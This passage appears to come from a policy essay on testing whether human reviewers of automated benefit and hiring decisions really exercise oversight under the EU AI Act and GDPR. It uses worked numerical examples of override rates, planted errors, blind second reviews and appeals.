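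A longer checklist may not help much, because one can always add more items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a test where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but an office whose reviewers rubber-stamp decisions could get a clear result from the checklist and so avoid the test. Regulators would catch more of these offices if they also tested some at random.

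An office should also decide in advance what result would count as failure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

### The ambiguity of the override rate

The share of outputs that officers override is the easiest figure to obtain. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that systems record both the action the software proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. An office can calculate the share from these records alone.

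Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases, and officers in both override 1 per cent of the outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs from the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 90 | 10 |
| Overrides that create an error | 10 | 90 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 1,080 |

The officers in office A have an excellent tool, check its results carefully, and find nine out of ten of its mistakes. Those in office B have a poor tool, do not read the files, and override 100 of its results at random so that they appear to be reviewing them. A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart.

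The EDPS wants external auditors to examine how far operators rely on outputs uncritically, and it cites the 95 per cent agreement rate for VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence software. It treats the figure as a reason to investigate, which seems right, because whether operators are relying on the software uncritically depends on how many of the accepted scores were wrong.

A minimum override rate would do harm. If a regulator expected 5 per cent, the officers in office A would have to override another 400 outputs, at least 390 of them correct. A change in the rate is more informative. If overrides fall from 6 per cent to 1 per cent in the month after an office doubles its caseload, and the software and the applicants are much the same, the officers are probably reading less carefully.

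### Inserting wrong outputs

An office can learn more by planting errors and counting how many its officers catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airports routinely do this with Threat Image Projection. The EDPS describes how the system adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for AI systems. In one of its examples, software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and supply the right range. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. But officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. An office could instead mix invented applicants into the normal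 queue. Missing an error in one of these cases would harm nobody, though experienced officials might learn to recognise them.

Suppose a benefits office adds 600 invented applications to an officer's work over several months. The software's output is right in 540 of them and wrong in 60. She catches 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. Because 60 is a small sample, her true rate could be higher or lower, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. To estimate a rate like hers to within five percentage points, the office would need about 290 wrong outputs. At half an hour each, she would need 145 hours to review them, plus the time to review the correct outputs mixed in with them.

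The result is good evidence that she reads the files, since an officer who approved everything would have caught none of the errors. But an officer who rejected three-quarters of all outputs at random could get the same result, so the office also has to check how many of the 540 correct outputs she overrode. If she overrode only 27, or 5 per cent, she can tell many wrong outputs from right ones.

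Her review may still make decisions less accurate overall. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of real cases, she would correct about 37 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 47 new ones. The test is too small to be conclusive. Its result is also consistent with her overriding only 3.5 per cent of correct outputs, in which case she would improve accuracy slightly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes detecting errors from the more demanding goal of synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The officer has shown that she can detect errors, but perhaps not that her review produces synergy.

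The catch rate also depends on which errors the office plants. Suppose 40 of the 60 were obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and 20 were subtle, such as an insurance payment that the software had counted as wages. She might have caught 38 of the obvious errors and only seven of the subtle ones. If four out of five real errors are subtle, she would catch about 47 per cent of all real errors in her normal work. An office can make the test more realistic by copying the software's past mistakes, but it cannot copy kinds of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

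If the office had spread the 60 errors across a team, the average could hide a serious problem. Six officers with ten errors each would reach the same total of 45 if five caught nine each and the sixth caught none. An applicant whose file went to the sixth officer would have had no real review. The confidence interval would also be too narrow, because it assumes that each error had the same chance of being caught.

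Planting errors to test reviewers works only if there is an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if each group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios, so an auditor could not simply mark her down for missing an error. For questions like this, an office has to look at how its officers reason.

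### Evidence from ordinary cases

An office can also ask a second officer to decide a sample of the cases in which the first accepted the software's output. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person checks the first person's decision and may defer to it. In the parallel version, neither knows what the other decided. For this test, the second officer should see neither the first officer's decision nor the software's score.

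This method finds real errors, including subtle ones that nobody would think of planting, but slowly. With the same officer and software as before, only about 1.4 per cent of the outputs she accepted would be wrong. A sample of 300 would take 150 hours to read and contain about four wrong outputs. The second officer would probably disagree with more than four, because careful people differ about matters such as hardship. The office would need to know how often two officers disagree when neither has seen a score, and a third person would have to examine the disputed files.

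Recording an officer's judgement before she sees the score also shows how the score changes it. Suppose her first view differs from the software's in 30 of 200 files, and a later examination finds that the software was right in 18 of these and she was right in 12. If she switched to the software's answer in 16 of the 18 and 10 of the 12, she gave way almost as often when she was right as when she was wrong. The numbers are small, but they suggest that she is following the score rather than going back to the file. The EDPS mentions asking for a prior decision as a way to detect automation bias in non-urgent tasks.

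Time per case is easy to measure, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention. Very short times are strong evidence of this, as at Cigna, where no doctor could have read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence of attention, since a file may be open without being read. Comparing times across files would help, because an officer who reads them will usually take longer over 40 pages of bank statements than over a two-page form, while one who only signs will probably spend about the same time on each.

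Written reasons can also be useful if the office asks for them both when officers agree with the software and when they disagree. The EDPS says that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. If only rejections need an explanation, agreeing is less work, and the office gets no reasons for the agreements, which are the cases it most needs to understand. One sentence may be enough if it mentions something specific, such as "the March payslip confirms the income figure". An auditor could remove the names from ten such sentences and try to match them to the right files. She would fail if the officer had written "I have considered all the relevant information" ten times. But if another program had written the reasons, she might succeed even though the officer had read nothing, so this check works best alongside planted errors.

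### What official guidance asks for

The EDPS comes closest to asking for evidence. Its 2025 paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation, calls for regular external audits of the people as well as the software. Auditors would check whether officers have enough time and information, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge outputs. The paper also proposes that organisations treat a system as autonomous if people rely heavily on its recommendations. It ends by calling for standard metrics of how well oversight works, which implies that organisations do not yet have them.

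AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, is not binding either. Besides the forced errors and the records, it recommends training that ends in an assessment. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It cautions about oversight that comes only afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This is stricter than the text of Article 14, which does not generally require a person to decide each case.

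Providers are also waiting for a European standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If it becomes a harmonised standard under the AI Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In February 2026 it was still under development, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, a German technology organisation that sells consulting on the subject. VDE expected the standard to cover technical measures, the deployer's own measures and the competence that overseers need.

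*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. An office would therefore have to show that its reviewers can override the system. Records with no overrides may not show whether reviewers never needed to intervene or failed to do so when they should have.

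Neither the EDPS nor AESIA sets a pass mark, so the officer who caught 45 of 60 errors has neither passed nor failed. A single mark for all uses would make little sense, because missing a quarter of the errors might be tolerable when a system proposes payment dates, but hardly when it proposes insulin doses, another of AESIA's examples.

### A duty to be aware

The AI Act's provision on automation bias does little to fill this gap. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers control only some of its causes, mainly the interface and the instructions. The deployer decides how many files an officer must finish, how much training she gets and what happens to her if she is wrong. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias.

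Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as just a duty to notify. A software company, for example, might think that an on-screen warning is enough.

They propose a more demanding reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not be enough. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary support", which they think should include helping overseers to be aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This is plausible, and it would be odd if that support did not include time to read. The objection that the Act leaves the workplace largely untouched is therefore strongest as a criticism of its wording, since a determined regulator could still do a good deal with Article 26.

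The regulator would then have to prove its case, and one wrongly approved application rarely shows that the officer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would probably rely on experts who examine the records. Time stamps and first judgements would give those experts evidence to examine. Without either, an office might suffer as Uber did in Amsterdam, when it could not document what its specialists had done.

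To show that it has dealt with automation bias, a provider might overcorrect and design its system to make officers doubt every output. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the applicants whose correct results officers had overturned. An office that rewarded its staff only for catching planted errors would also encourage too much doubt, which is another reason to count unnecessary overrides.

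Some systems escape the high-risk category because they supposedly only support a human assessment. The awareness duty does not apply to them, although Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may rely too much on these systems as well. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, an organisation can meet Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score largely determines the result.

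Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards should refer to the latest research on the bias. They think that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. Their fallback is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The number of files each officer handles in a day would at least be a more useful item on such a checklist than whether the officer had read a warning.

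### Justification before adoption

Testing reviewers is expensive, and some of them will fail. An organisation might look for a better use of the money than having a person review every case. Green, the critic of human oversight policies, proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval.

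This would cover choices that a caseworker cannot change, such as what the software predicts and where the threshold is set. It might have stopped Robodebt, because the agency would have had to defend income averaging before it sent out any debt notices. The agency would also have to produce test results, like those for the officer with the 60 errors, before anyone relied on her.

Review before adoption causes delay and creates work for people who can read technical evidence. A council that votes on a 200-page justification it has not understood would also be rubber-stamping. Reviewers at that stage also cannot know individual applicants' circumstances, such as that one applicant's €9,000 was for a funeral.

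Current EU law would not accept such a procedure in place of a human decision. The EDPS recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment as an addition to human oversight. The AI Act makes public bodies and some companies assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify a regulator of the results, but the public does not have to approve them. However, a national parliament that used its power under the GDPR to authorise automated decisions could make Green's procedure part of the law, probably with a right to human review.

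### Institutionalised distrust

In a 2023 article that the EDPS summarises, Laux assumes that overseers may be biased, incompetent or too close to the organisation they check. He draws on theories of democracy in which people can trust institutions partly because those institutions do not take anyone's good intentions for granted. Under his proposal, organisations would justify their systems in writing and publish how their oversight works, including any test results. Overseers would serve limited terms, have narrow powers and decide in groups, and people affected could go to court.

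Much of this concerns motives, which case review alone does not improve. A racist officer may read every file and still act on his prejudice. That would be harder if a colleague judged the same cases separately and somebody else took over his post after two years. But rotation also removes people just as they have learned where the software tends to fail, and a second decision on each of 10,000 files, at half an hour each, would take another 5,000 hours.

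The EDPS adds that the approach may not work if the whole organisation's norms are biased, since group members may then share the bias. Laux himself describes it as scaffolding for good local arrangements, not as a guarantee. Nothing in the AI Act or the GDPR seems to prevent an office from adopting most of these measures. The measures might make it easier to show that human involvement was real, but they would not excuse the office from involving a human where Article 22 requires one.

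### Watching the results as a whole

Some failures are almost invisible in single cases. Suppose an office of 20 officers decides 4,000 applications a month, 200 of them from self-employed people, and a software update raises the refusal rate for this group from 20 to 40 per cent. Each officer sees about ten self-employed applicants a month and would notice two extra refusals at most. Someone looking at the whole office's figures would see refusals in this group rise from 40 to 80.

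*Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs before they cause harm. People who monitor the totals can have the software retrained or change how the office works, which an officer reviewing a single file usually cannot do.

The monitoring needs few people, but they must have statistical skills, and to look for discrimination they may need sensitive data about applicants. It also comes late, because the 40 extra people have already been refused by the time anyone sees the monthly total. The EDPS makes similar points about reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards, and adds that people outside the sample get no remedy for errors in their own cases. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's output is uncertain.

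Monitoring could meet much of Article 14, especially the duty to detect anomalies. Someone would still need the power to override the software in a particular case, and an organisation that followed AESIA's advice would still have to review every case. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, monitoring cannot replace a human decision unless one of the exceptions applies.

### A human on appeal

Of these alternatives, the law most clearly allows appeal in place of case review. EU law allows this under the exceptions to Article 22, and UK law allows it for most significant decisions. If the system is high-risk under the AI Act, the organisation must still assign people to oversee it.

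Appeals let an office focus its officers' time on people who contest a refusal. If an office refuses 1,000 applications and receives 100 appeals, spending two hours on each appeal would take 200 hours, while spending half an hour on every refusal would take 500. The appellants would get a much better hearing, but no officer would hear from the other 900 people.

The office would also have to show that the appeals are real. Their success rate is as ambiguous as the override rate. If 40 of the 100 appeals succeed, the reviewers may be careful, or the software may be so bad that even careless reviewers notice its mistakes. Planted errors and blind second decisions would help test the appeals too.

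To find wrong refusals that the appeals miss, the office could reopen a random 100 of the 900 refusals that nobody contested. If nine were wrong, the office could estimate that about 80 of the 900 were wrong, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 150. If it were 80, the appeals would have corrected only about a third of all the wrong refusals. If most of the nine involved irregular incomes, the office could start sending such cases to an officer before refusing them, so that a person would read those applicants' files without an appeal.
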